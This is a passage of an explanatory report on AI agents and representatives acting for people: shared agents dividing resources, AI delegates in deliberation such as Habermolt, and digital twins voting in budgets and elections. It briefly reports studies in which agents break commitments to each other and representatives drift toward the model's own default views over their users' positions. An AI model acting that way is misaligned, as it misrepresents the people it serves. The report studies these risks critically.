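People also overuse shared resources when they can't communicate. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) reports a series of experiments in which people drew on a common resource. Some groups could talk once or repeatedly, some could punish members, and some could do both. Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, reports that in such laboratory studies isolated, anonymous people take too much, but just letting them talk reduces the overuse and raises their joint earnings. In theory, talk shouldn't help, because nothing forces people to keep their promises.

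Messages helped AI agents less consistently. They raised Opus 5's score on the computing budget from 7% to 30%, but at the clinic, Opus 5's agents did better without messages (81.0% against 69.5% in matched runs). The clinic agents could still share information through patient notes, so messages may mostly have been a distraction. *CooperBench*, which tests pairs and teams of coding agents, found that agents break their commitments to each other.

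A separate AI for each person isn't always worse than a shared one. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three choose the best of three job candidates. In some groups, each member had a private AI assistant, and in others, one assistant addressed everyone. With either arrangement, 26 of 46 groups chose correctly, compared with 15 of 46 without AI. However, the assistants only managed the discussion, and members earned a bonus only if they all chose the best candidate, so nobody could gain at the others' expense.

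### Whose priorities a shared agent follows

A single agent for the whole group would solve Iris's problem by running 5 jobs for each person. That is easy when everyone's jobs are worth the same, but otherwise the agent has to decide whose jobs matter more.

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared agent's task as maximising a weighted sum of its users' interests. The weights have to come from outside the calculation. If an employer sets them, the agent serves the employer's priorities, which may differ from those the users would agree on. *Harness-MU* (2026), a design for shared agents, requires them to respect the organisation's hierarchy.

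The shared agent in *Worse Together* had no explicit weights for the computing jobs, so it had to judge their importance from users' descriptions. Paliskara and colleagues scored it using values they assigned in line with those descriptions. Changing the size of these values but not their order had little effect on how often the shared agent beat the separate ones.

Real users could exploit this arrangement by exaggerating. The researcher who said Friday was fine lost her place to people who described urgent deadlines, so she might invent a deadline next time. Yang and colleagues warn that without a clear rule for resolving conflicts, models may favour whoever sounds most assertive. Separate agents don't remove the incentive to exaggerate, but they do give each user an agent that tries to argue for them.

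### What users must reveal, and how they could spot neglect

A shared agent can weigh only the needs it knows about. In the group bookings, it could read every user's notes, including their medical conditions, while each separate agent could read only its own user's notes. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the model that was best at arranging meetings succeeded 85.2% of the time when users disclosed everything about their availability and 75.0% when they disclosed only part of it.

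Users who reveal more to a shared agent also have more information that could leak. In another of Yang and colleagues' tests, some users tried to get confidential information out of a shared agent. Claude Sonnet 5's score for protecting it fell from 99.7 to 91.1 out of 100 over ten rounds. GPT-5.6-sol scored 99.9 for privacy but often failed to help people who were entitled to the information.

A user would find it hard to tell whether a shared agent had neglected them. The researcher with the routine checks could ask how many had finished and learn that none had. The agent made the right decision if the launch review needed the tokens, but he couldn't judge that without knowing about the other researchers' work. One night with no results proves little, but he would deserve an explanation if it happened ten nights in a row.

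Yang and colleagues recommend basing an agent's authority on an explicit policy that others can audit and letting users contest its decisions. For the computing budget, this could mean publishing the priority rule in advance and recording why each job was cancelled. Users could then check each cancellation against the rule, though the record might have to withhold other people's private reasons.

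Keeping personal agents alongside a leader would give each user an agent that could check the record and object. In one version of the computing experiment, the personal agents were told not to dispute the leader's decisions unless they had new facts. Adding this rule and one about releasing unused tokens changed the group's score by less than one percentage point, so discouraging objections may bring little benefit.

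## Consensus-finding: AI representatives that argue for absent people

Besides dividing money, goods or computing time, groups sometimes have to agree on a joint statement, for example when residents send their council a shared view on a new tax. An AI representative can take part for someone who is absent, but the statement then depends on what the representative writes in that person's name.

Jarrett and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained language models to argue for absent people and tested whether groups still reached equivalent results. Habermolt, a public website launched in 2026, let people send AI representatives to discussions without having to join themselves. Neither project shows that a representative can replace what people learn by taking part.

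### From opinions to a joint statement

Jarrett and colleagues' work builds on the Habermas Machine, a DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts perhaps 32 possible group statements. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines these predicted rankings as if they were votes. Members rank the best drafts, criticise the winner, then rank revised versions.

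Jarrett and colleagues used a simpler version. Three to five people wrote opinions, read one draft statement, criticised it and received one revision. They never saw each other's opinions or criticisms, so their arguments could reach each other only through the system.

### The same result from different words

Jarrett and colleagues judge representatives by the group's result, not by how closely they copy people's words. Let A be the group of real people, B the same group with representatives in place of some or all of them, and V the average value of the result to a participant under a decision procedure, or mechanism, M. The representatives are perfect if

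V(A, M) = V(B, M)

for every participant and every mechanism under consideration.

In one example, a participant criticised a draft about a wealth tax, writing that the tax should be mandatory but that rich people would leave the country if it was too severe. The best representative agreed with the draft and added that the tax shouldn't be severe enough to drive people abroad. The two texts share few phrases, but a consensus-finding system could easily produce the same statement from either.

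A representative can also closely match a user's wording but misstate their position. Suppose a user would write, "I'd accept this tax if the rate stayed at 1%", and the representative writes "10%" instead. Nine of the ten words match, but the representative's statement might support a tax the user opposes.

Whether a difference is only stylistic depends on the mechanism. If a representative makes its user's points in half as many words, the user loses influence under a system that favours longer comments, but not under one that weighs everyone's points equally. The definition therefore covers every mechanism under consideration.

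A representative can write nonsense and still meet this definition if the user's own criticism would not have affected the mechanism's result. Testing the representative with a mechanism whose result does depend on the user's criticism would expose the problem, but Jarrett and colleagues' experiment used only one mechanism.

### Training the representatives

The data came from 1,662 group sessions with 2,290 people in the United Kingdom. Jarrett and colleagues used 1,332 sessions to train two models, one with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and one with 30 billion. They tested the models on the other 330 sessions, which involved different people and questions.

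The models could already write and were fine-tuned (trained further) on examples that each contained a question, a person's opinion, the draft statement and the criticism that the person actually wrote. The most useful extra information was what the same person had written about other questions. Models given only a person's demographics or numerical positions on other questions predicted the person's criticism much less well.

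The representatives wrote only the criticisms. The real participants wrote their own opinions, so each representative started with a clear account of what its user thought. An agent that has to work out an absent person's opinion has a harder task.

### Replacing one person or the whole group

Jarrett and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with the same models before fine-tuning. They used the models to replace either one person's criticism or everyone's, then let the system write a new revised statement. A separate model estimated how much each replaced participant would agree with that statement. Estimated agreement fell significantly with the original models but little or not at all with the fine-tuned ones.

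A larger model, PaLM 2, also compared the new statements with those the system had written from people's real criticisms. When one person was replaced, the weakest representative scored only 13 percentage points below the benchmark for real criticisms. When everyone was replaced (about four people on average), the gap grew to 30 points. The fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model did notably better than the others in that harder test.

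The smaller gap when one member is replaced is weak evidence that the representatives understood their users. Jarrett and colleagues observed that the system tends to disregard unusual criticisms, so the other members' comments can hide one representative's mistake. If everyone uses the same model, the representatives' mistakes may be similar and no longer look unusual.

Bland representatives could be a particular problem for people with minority views. In the wealth-tax example, the smaller fine-tuned model wrote only that it agreed and that the draft "captures the nuances of the issue well." It omitted the user's worry about rich people leaving. Tessler and colleagues report that the Habermas Machine gave minority views more than proportional weight after people had criticised its drafts. A dissenter whose representative just agrees would lose that chance to influence the statement.

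All these models are old and small by current standards, so newer ones would probably write better criticisms. A bigger weakness is that no participant judged the new statements. A model produced the agreement scores, which covered only the people whom representatives had replaced. A single bad representative could therefore have made the result worse for everyone else without affecting the score. Jarrett and colleagues intended their representatives for simulations that test a procedure before people use it, and warned against using them to replace accountable human decision-makers.

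### Replaying whole discussions

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed 100 human group discussions with AI agents in place of all the participants. The groups had discussed a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent began with one participant's initial answer. All the agents ran on the same DeepSeek model, either in ordinary chat mode or in a mode that reasons before answering.

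In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, people reached full agreement 51.1% of the time, compared with 85.2% for agents in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Agents would therefore often have reported full agreement when a group of people would have split three to one.

The agents might have agreed because they recognised a famous puzzle and knew the answer. To test this, Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with unrelated words. The reasoning agents still agreed in 98.7% of the 100 groups, but 74% of the groups now agreed on a wrong answer, so knowing the solution can't fully explain the agreement.

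The task was a logic puzzle, so the result may not apply to political questions, and the agents knew only their users' first answers. Shao also mentions a contrasting result on a subjective task, where agents agreed too little. The direction of the error may depend on the topic, which would make it hard to correct for.

### How Habermolt builds a representative

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. Each agent interviews its user and saves what it learns in a text file that serves as its memory. On a schedule the user sets, the agent looks through open discussions and joins those where it judges that it knows enough. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences without consulting the user. If the user sends it to a particular discussion, it first interviews the user about that topic.

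The agents read each other's opinions and can propose statements for the whole group. Every agent then ranks all the proposals, and the site picks a winner using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares proposals in pairs. A proposal that beats each of the others in these comparisons always wins.

One of the site's discussions was about banning social media for children under 15. Suppose five agents rank three statements:

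| Number of agents | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ban it | "Protect children online" | Let parents decide |
| 2 | Let parents decide | "Protect children online" | Ban it |
| 1 | "Protect children online" | Ban it | Let parents decide |

"Protect children online" beats each of the other statements by three votes to two, although only one agent ranks it first. Nobody gets the result they like least, which is a reasonable kind of fairness, but the statement doesn't specify what a government should do.

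Habermolt's real winning statements were also hard to act on. Two AI judges gave them average scores of 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily someone could act on them. Statements that a single model wrote after reading all the opinions, with instructions to be specific, scored 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't be both highly representative and highly specific, but their judges disagreed about how much representativeness is lost. Compared with a standard AI summary, the specific version represented agents better in only 26% of clear comparisons according to one judge and 87% according to the other.

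### How well the representatives matched their users

By the time of the study, the site had 159 agents, 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. They didn't ask users to write their own opinions for comparison, so the study has no direct measure of preference fidelity.

Opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions from memory began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". Since 36 people are very unlikely to have chosen those words independently, the agents were probably filling gaps in their memories with the model's usual answer.

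This evidence is indirect, since people who agree should have similar opinions. Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and people willing to do one may hold more distinctive views. But a longer memory didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) similarly reports that models' predictions of survey answers tracked the average answer to each question but didn't capture how individuals differed from it. An interview on the topic may help more than a long general profile.

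### What users corrected

Users can read and edit their agent's memory, opinions, rankings and proposed statements. They can also withdraw an opinion or ask the agent to rewrite it, and the site recalculates the winner after any change. Once a week, the site emails each user about the action by their agent that is most likely to have misrepresented them.

Only 8 of the 91 people who submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site ever revised one. This is more likely because most people didn't check than because the agents were usually right. Low and Duys, two of the site's creators, argue in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (2026) that people have little reason to check when a discussion won't change anything. Users might check more carefully if an agent were helping to set their rent.

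In the few corrections they made, users often softened claims, for example by describing AI as "supporting" rather than "essential" infrastructure. Others added a position that the agent had left out. The site's instructions probably caused some of these errors, because they told agents to take a clear position, avoid words such as "however" and not present both sides. These instructions were meant to prevent bland summaries, but agents also need to be able to express a user's mixed feelings.

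Rewriting didn't always help. When one user objected that Soviet central planning had failed, the agent added the point but kept its argument for world government, and the user gave up. Correcting an agent's memory affects only future discussions, so a user whose agent has made the same mistake in 30 discussions has to find and fix each one.

### A representative can't learn for its user

Suppose Nora opposes quiet hours in her apartment building because she likes to play the piano in the evening. At a residents' meeting, she would meet a nurse who sleeps before night shifts and change her mind. If she instead sends an agent given only her original view, it will argue against a rule she would have come to support.

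A better agent might predict her change of mind and vote for quiet hours. By Jarrett and colleagues' definition, it would be a perfect representative, since the building gets the same rule as if she had attended. But Nora would come home to a rule she still opposes, and she wouldn't have heard the nurse. She might resent the rule or ignore it.

The main objection to delegating deliberation is that people have to take part themselves to change their preferences, gain empathy and justify their views to each other. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) make this argument in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, citing research in which people who deliberated became better informed and more willing to accept results they hadn't wanted at first. They would use AI to summarise, translate and moderate discussions, but not to reach conclusions for people.

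Results from the Habermas Machine offer some support for this view. Tessler and colleagues report that groups were less divided after using it, even though members never spoke to each other. Writing an opinion and responding to a fair summary of other people's views may therefore be enough to change minds, but an AI representative does both tasks in the person's place.

### Letting the agent change its mind

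One reply is that an agent can update its position as it hears new arguments. This could help with the first version of Nora's problem, where the agent argues for a view she would have dropped, but only if the agent changes its position for the same reasons its user would.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of this. The researchers put AI agents with the profiles of invented Korean citizens into groups of six to discuss policy questions. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides over three rounds. The researchers then repeated the exercise with agents that could see only their own earlier comments. For five of the six models tested, the groups ended with nearly the same balance of opinion as in the first exercise, which means much of the movement didn't depend on hearing other agents.

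They also compared agents with a real event, a 2017 public deliberation on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. Before the three-day session, 59.3% of the citizens who took a side favoured finishing the reactors, and 59.2% did afterwards. Agents built from the records of people surveyed beforehand ended between 30.6% and 49.1% in favour, depending on the model.

Those agents knew only five facts about each person, such as age and party, so an agent that had interviewed its user might do better. The total could also have stayed stable while people changed sides in opposite directions. But interviews may not solve another problem. Adding one line that reminded an agent of its starting position made it far less likely to change sides. A developer can therefore adjust how readily an agent changes sides, but still not know what its user would have learned.

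An agent that uses its own judgment may also drift towards the model's opinions. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) asked models either to predict how invented American voters would vote or to judge what would serve those voters in the long term. On disputed issues, Claude Sonnet's votes matched its own default view for 57% of voters when it predicted their votes and 72% when it judged their long-term interests. Other models showed the same pattern. If Nora's agent drops her position, she needs to know whether the cause was the nurse's argument or the model's default view.

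### Bringing the arguments back to the user

Another reply is that users can learn from what their agents bring back. Nora could read the nurse's argument and decide for herself. Habermolt makes this possible, but Low and colleagues can't tell whether a user who edits an opinion has been persuaded or is fixing an error, so they suggest asking. The low number of edits also shows that making the material available isn't enough.

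The best evidence that people learn this way comes from *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 746 people helped divide a budget among AI safety priorities in three ways: joining a discussion themselves, sending an agent that had interviewed them, or giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. People's own views changed significantly after all three, and more after direct discussion than after sending an agent.

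This weakens the claim that delegation doesn't change users' minds, but supports the claim that users lose something by not taking part themselves. Some of the change could be ordinary inconsistency or an effect of being interviewed, since it occurred even with the single AI. Participants also never talked with each other. In the "direct" version, each participant talked with four AI agents playing other citizens, so the experiment couldn't measure what someone gains from meeting a real nurse with a sleep problem.

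An agent could do more to help its user learn by bringing back the strongest argument against the user's position and asking for a response before it submits a final ranking. This would take the user a few minutes, much less than a meeting, and would give the agent an actual answer instead of a prediction.

### People who would otherwise be absent

Low and Duys's strongest reply is that most people affected by a decision never take part. If Nora works evenings and can't attend the residents' meeting, she must choose between an imperfect representative and no voice. Citizens' assemblies, in which a sample of the public studies an issue and makes recommendations, usually have room for only 50 to 200 people.

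Participants in Anthis and colleagues' experiment seemed to accept this kind of compromise. Most preferred to take part themselves, but they preferred an agent to the single AI. Sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

People can feel fairly treated even when their agents have unequal influence. In 5,947 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that an agent moved the final budget closer to its user's wishes if the user told it to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state exact figures. Speaking later also helped. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on any of the other four models, and agents on Mistral Large had less. The user's instructions and the quality of the model can therefore affect political influence as well as prices. Organisers could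 reduce some of these differences by limiting message length, rotating the speaking order and giving everyone the same model, although a single model might make opinions more alike.

There is also little evidence yet that AI representatives reach people who are usually left out. Habermolt's users had to find the site, sign up and talk to an agent, and people without the time or confidence to attend a meeting may not do that either. Organisers might invite fewer people if they think AI can speak for the rest. *The Empty Chair* (2025) tested AI-generated voices for missing groups in a student assembly. Participants strongly agreed that the tool helped them discuss missing perspectives, but one warned that it could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices."

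## Voting by digital twin: policy choices, budgets and shareholder ballots

An AI representative that votes has a narrower task than one that deliberates, because it only chooses between options. Researchers can also check its ballot against the one its user cast. Several have done this with digital twins in simulated votes on government policies and city budgets, but none of the twins' votes counted.

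### Predicting choices between policies

In 2024, Jairo Gudiño, Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo tested whether language models could predict which policies individual Brazilians preferred. Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), reprints the study and extends the idea to political parties.

The data came from a website that ran during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. It showed visitors two proposals at a time, most of them from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro, and asked which they preferred. The 67 proposals make 2,211 possible pairs, but the 267 participants made only 8,719 choices, about 33 each. A twin that could fill in the rest would save them a lot of work.

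The researchers trained six models on the choices of half the participants, along with details such as their age, education and political leaning. They then used the models to predict the other half's choices from the same kinds of details. LLaMA-2, a small Meta model from 2023, predicted 77% of the choices correctly. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral and Falcon predicted about 70% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were given no earlier choices by the people in the second half, so they were closer to twins of a type of voter than of an individual.

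The researchers compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that people back whatever their side's candidate proposes. The models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons. When left-wing participants chose between a proposal from Lula's programme and one that wasn't in it, the bundle rule was right 71% of the time and every model was right at least 80% of the time. The rule makes no prediction when both proposals come from the same candidate, but the models predicted 65% to 77% of those choices correctly.

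This suggests that a person's choice of candidate leaves out much of what they want on policy. But some proposals may be popular with everyone, so a harder baseline to beat would be a rule that always picks the more popular of the two. When the researchers swapped the order of the proposals, some of the models also gave the same answer less than 70% of the time, which is a serious fault in a model meant to vote for someone.

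The models were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The researchers scored each proposal by how often people chose it when it appeared. Scores from a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, explained about 30% of the variation in the full group's scores. Adding a model's predictions for another fifth of the participants raised this to about 75%. When the sample was a random 25% of participants, the predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points.

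### Would a relative do better?

Whether 70% to 77% is good depends partly on how well people predict each other. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where relatives often have to decide which treatment an unconscious patient would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviewed studies in which patients said what they would choose in hypothetical situations, such as a coma, and their surrogates, the people who would decide for them, predicted the answers. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, put the surrogates' accuracy at about 68%, across 16 studies and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs.

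Surrogates whom the patients had picked did no better than next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't help. According to *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, such discussions seem only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know, so surrogates may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

People may also assume that others think as they do. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. The participants expected their partners to decide much as they would. AI representatives may have a similar weakness. Low and colleagues found near-identical opinions on Habermolt, which probably came from the model's usual answers.

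Park and colleagues' agents and the newer *Twin-2K-500* twins both matched about 70% of people's survey answers, close to relatives' raw accuracy of 68% in predicting patients' medical decisions. Surveys and medical decisions are too different for this comparison to show whether twins or relatives predict better. The 68% figure also isn't adjusted for patients who would change their own answers.

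Matching relatives' accuracy at predicting a patient's wishes is easier than it might seem. Shalowitz and colleagues wrote a simple rule that used no information about any particular patient. It predicted that people would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In scenarios where the two could be compared, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%.

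However, a rule like this fails everyone who disagrees with the majority. In one survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75% of 1,311 American adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that refuses treatment for everyone in that state would go against the wishes of everyone who would want to be kept alive, and its average accuracy of 75% would not reveal this.

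### Similar accuracy, opposite results

Errors that affect one side more than the other can change the result of a vote. Suppose 2,000 people each send a twin to vote on a measure that 1,100 of them (55%) support.

| | Yes votes from supporters | Yes votes from opponents | Total yes | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People vote themselves | 1,100 | 0 | 1,100 (55%) | – |
| Twins match 80% of each side | 880 | 180 | 1,060 (53%) | 80% |
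| Twins match 75% of supporters and 85% of opponents | 825 | 135 | 960 (48%) | 79.5% |

The measure passes with the first set of twins and fails with the second, although their average accuracy is almost the same. When twins are equally accurate on both sides, their errors shrink the majority but tend not to reverse it. In the last row, 275 supporters' twins vote no but only 135 opponents' twins vote yes, so the measure loses a net 140 votes.

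Equal accuracy is less reassuring in a small group. If only 100 people vote and each twin has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the same measure fails about a quarter of the time. Twins that run on the same model may also share mistakes, which would make a wrong result more likely even in a large group.

Anyone who reports a twin's accuracy should therefore report it separately for supporters and opponents. Organisers could then also correct the total. For example, if twins match 75% of supporters and 85% of opponents, a reported 48% means true support of (48 − 15) / (75 − 15) = 55%. Organisers would still not know which twins had voted wrongly, and they would need a sample of real votes to measure the accuracy. A large enough sample could settle the question without any twins.

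Studies should also report accuracy separately for different groups, because people whose twins are less accurate have less influence on the result. Suppose 100 graduates and 100 non-graduates all support a measure. If the twins vote correctly for 80% of the graduates, they cast 80 votes for it and 20 against, a net gain of 60. If they vote correctly for 65% of the non-graduates, they cast 65 for and 35 against, a net gain of only 30. Each non-graduate then has half as much influence as a graduate, even though everyone has one vote.

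In the Brazilian study, all six models predicted liberals' choices more accurately than those of conservatives and centrists, and college-educated people's choices more accurately than other people's. More liberals than conservatives took part, but the gap between them remained when the researchers trained the models on equal numbers of each. A measure supported mostly by conservatives could therefore lose votes because of the twins' errors, and this would not be visible in the average accuracy.

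### Twins of lawmakers and parties

In a thesis, Gudiño-Rosero found a similar political gap with a different kind of twin. Agents for 138 Swiss lawmakers were built from records of their votes, speeches and other documents from 2003 to 2023. Each agent wrote an explanation of its lawmaker's position, starting from how that lawmaker had actually voted, rather than voting itself. A party-level twin then combined the explanations into a joint statement over five rounds of feedback.

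To test how well the agents represented individual lawmakers, the thesis compared the agents' ratings of party press releases with those of a language model that read the same lawmakers' speeches on the proposals in question. The correlation was 0.68 for the Social Democrats, 0.43 for the liberal FDP and 0.22 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party. It may be lower for conservative lawmakers because their views vary more, or because they describe problems more often than they demand action, which would give a model less from which to infer their positions. Gaps in the model's training data could also be responsible.

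The party-level twins wrote statements on 12 proposals that went to a popular vote. Gudiño-Rosero grouped each party's lawmakers into factions by how they had voted, and counted a faction as represented if its agents rated the statement at least 3.75 out of 5 on average. The twin's statement clearly represented more factions than the party's own press release on 10 of 12 proposals for the Social Democrats, 7 of 11 for the Swiss People's Party and 3 of 7 for the small Evangelical People's Party.

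In one case, the centrist party Die Mitte opposed a climate fund. Its press release and its twin's statement both warned about the cost to the federal budget. The twin added concerns about pressure on the cantons and too much central control, but left out the press release's point about existing biodiversity spending.

The comparison favoured the twins because the agents that rated their statements had also given feedback on earlier drafts. A press release also has a different purpose, since a party may use it to persuade voters and look united. Voters might learn less from a statement that every faction accepts, because it can hide disagreements within the party.

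### Filling in a budget ballot

Participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money, is harder for a twin because people choose several projects from a long list. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) used the votes of 180 university students on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs in Zurich. In the main comparison, each student picked 5 of 24 projects. The researchers had GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 vote on the same list, with and without a short profile of each student's district, favourite type of project and concern about cost.

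The similarity score for two ballots is the number of projects on both divided by the number on at least one. Two five-project ballots that share two projects score 2/8 = 0.25, and two random ballots score about 0.13 on average. Profiles raised GPT-4's average score from 0.18 to 0.30 and LLaMA-2's from 0.14 to 0.21. Even with a profile, GPT-4 therefore picked only about two of the five projects its student had chosen.

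Without profiles, GPT-4 strongly favoured transport projects, especially cycling ones, perhaps because it relied on a stereotype of students. LLaMA-2 favoured projects for children and cheaper projects, while the students tended to choose more expensive ones.

Profiles reduced these biases but introduced another. The students gave about half of their votes to projects that matched their district and interests, but GPT-4 gave such projects a larger share. A student who says she cares most about transport may still vote for a playground in another district because the children there need one. Her twin's profile includes her interests but not her willingness to vote for something else. In a budget vote, twins like this could make a city's residents look more selfish than they are.

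Reversing the order in which the projects were listed also changed LLaMA-2's overall ranking, with slightly more than half of all pairs of projects switching places. The explanations for individual votes still sounded convincing, so a user who read only her own twin's reasons wouldn't have noticed the problem.

Making the models more random made their ballots more varied, like human ballots. But the added variety came from chance, so it didn't bring any twin's votes closer to its own student's.

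### From two options to 33

Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, built twins of 505 voters in a real 2023 budget vote in Aarau, Switzerland, where residents divided 10 points among at least 3 of 33 projects. They based the twins on surveys about the voters' background, politics, favourite types of project and hopes for the result. They also made twins for a survey with five projects and for American national elections.

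| Vote | Options | Average match between twins and people |
|---|---|---|
| US national elections | 2 | 84.5% |
| Aarau survey | 5 | 28.0% |
| Aarau budget vote | 33 | 5.7% |

The measure is stricter than it looks because it counts pairs of projects rather than single choices. A voter who approves 3 of 33 projects ranks each of them above the other 30, which makes 90 preferences. If her twin approves one of those three projects and two others, it matches 28 of the 90, or 31%.

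Even so, 5.7% is very low. On a straightforward reading of the measure, a twin that picked three projects at random would match about 8.5% of the preferences of a voter who also picked three. A twin that picked a single favourite at random would be right 3% of the time. The Aarau twins therefore showed little sign of predicting individual voters' preferences.

The American result is less impressive than it looks, because those twins had been given their voter's party affiliation (Democrat, Republican or independent), and party alone predicts most people's votes. An ordinary machine-learning model that used the same kinds of information did slightly better overall than the language models.

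Human inconsistency doesn't seem to explain the errors. When the ballot format changed, people's choices stayed 97% consistent, compared with 71% to 76% for most of the language models. The human figure is high partly because the researchers derived some of the simpler ballots from the points people had given. All the models in both budget studies are now old. Newer ones might do better, but they would still have to infer 33 preferences from a short survey.

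### Which voting rule copes best with the errors?

The twins and the voters differed much less in the budgets their votes produced than in their individual ballots, especially under proportional rules. The usual counting rule, utilitarian greedy, funds projects in order of popularity until the money runs out. Under the method of equal shares, a proportional rule, each voter controls an equal part of the budget and a project wins if its supporters can pay for it from their parts, so a majority can't spend all the money.

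Majumdar and colleagues counted the twins' ballots and the human ballots under the same rule and compared the winners. On average, the winners matched 69.9% under equal shares and Phragmén's rule, another proportional method. This was 31.6% higher than under the greedy method. Equal shares usually funds more projects, which makes a match easier, but its advantage was still 22.8% when the researchers compared the same number of winners.

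For example, suppose 100 residents have $100,000 to spend, so each controls $1,000. A $5,000 bench has 12 supporters, and any five of them can pay for it if they haven't spent their money elsewhere. If six supporters' twins fail to vote for the bench, the other six can still fund it. Now suppose that under the greedy method, two $60,000 projects have 52 and 48 votes and the budget covers only one. If three twins wrongly switch from the first project to the second, the second gets the $60,000.

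Proportional rules therefore seem to withstand twins' errors better, but a stable outcome doesn't necessarily represent voters well. A rule that always funded the same projects, whatever the ballots, would be perfectly stable. In Aarau, equal shares kept 84% of the winning projects even when the researchers removed 80% of the voters, so twins could vote badly without changing the outcome much.

Equal shares also works only when there is something to divide, so it can't protect a yes-or-no vote like the one on the 55% measure, where uneven errors reverse the result. Majumdar and colleagues compared proportional rules with the greedy method, and used simple majority counts mainly for the American elections. Their results don't show which rule would be best for a question that could be framed as either a yes-or-no vote or a division of funds, such as whether to build one large pool or let several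 neighbourhoods choose.

### Twins compared with not voting

Even a twin that is a poor substitute for voting in person may be better than no vote. Majumdar and colleagues used surveys to identify Aarau voters who resembled typical abstainers in having little interest in politics, weak digital skills or low trust in institutions. They removed these voters' ballots, measured how much the result changed, and then added twins in their place.

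The researchers scored the twins by how much of the consistency lost without the absent voters they recovered. If the result without these voters is 80% consistent with the full vote, and twins raise this to 90%, they have recovered half of the loss. In one test, 126 of 252 voters had low engagement. Twins for 94 of them recovered up to 50% more of the lost consistency than twins for randomly chosen voters did. Recovery was also somewhat higher under the proportional rules.

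However, these "abstainers" had all voted and answered two long surveys. Real abstainers leave much less information for a twin to use. When the researchers left out what voters had said about their favourite types of project, the match with human ballots fell by 18.1%, a larger drop than from leaving out any other kind of information.

Whether twins improve on abstention also depends on who is missing. The next table returns to the measure with 1,100 supporters and 900 opponents.

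| Who votes | Yes | No | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in person | 1,100 | 900 | Passes |
| 40% of supporters and 20% of opponents stay home | 660 | 720 | Fails |
| The same, with twins that match 80% of absent people on each side | 1,048 | 952 | Passes |
| Half of each side stays home | 550 | 450 | Passes |
| The same, with twins that match 60% of absent supporters and 80% of absent opponents | 970 | 1,030 | Fails |

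When one side abstains more than the other, mediocre twins can still help. In the third row, any accuracy above about 62% on both sides would restore the right result. But when both sides abstain at the same rate, voters already produce the right result, and biased twins can reverse it. To decide whether twins would help, an organiser would need to know how absent people differ from voters, which is usually the hardest thing to find out.

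Some people also abstain on purpose. Majumdar and colleagues say twins would be irrelevant or unwelcome to them, and limit their argument to people who want to take part but face a barrier. A twin that votes for someone who chose to abstain would misrepresent her, even if it predicted her opinion accurately.

### AI representatives for shareholders

Low turnout is also the main argument for using twins in company votes. Many people own shares through mutual funds, whose managers usually vote on their behalf. Some funds now let investors choose a general voting policy, such as one that emphasises the environment, but only 2% of eligible investors joined a pilot by Vanguard, a large fund manager.

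*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each investor an AI representative, but does not test the design. The representative would learn from the investor's answers to questions about their background, views and reasons, then estimate the chance that they would support each proposal. The fund would weight each estimate by how much money the investor had put in.

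| Investor | Investment | Estimated chance of support | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | $50,000 | 40% | 20 points |
| Ben | $30,000 | 90% | 27 points |
| Chloe | $20,000 | 70% | 14 points |
| Total | $100,000 | | 61% |

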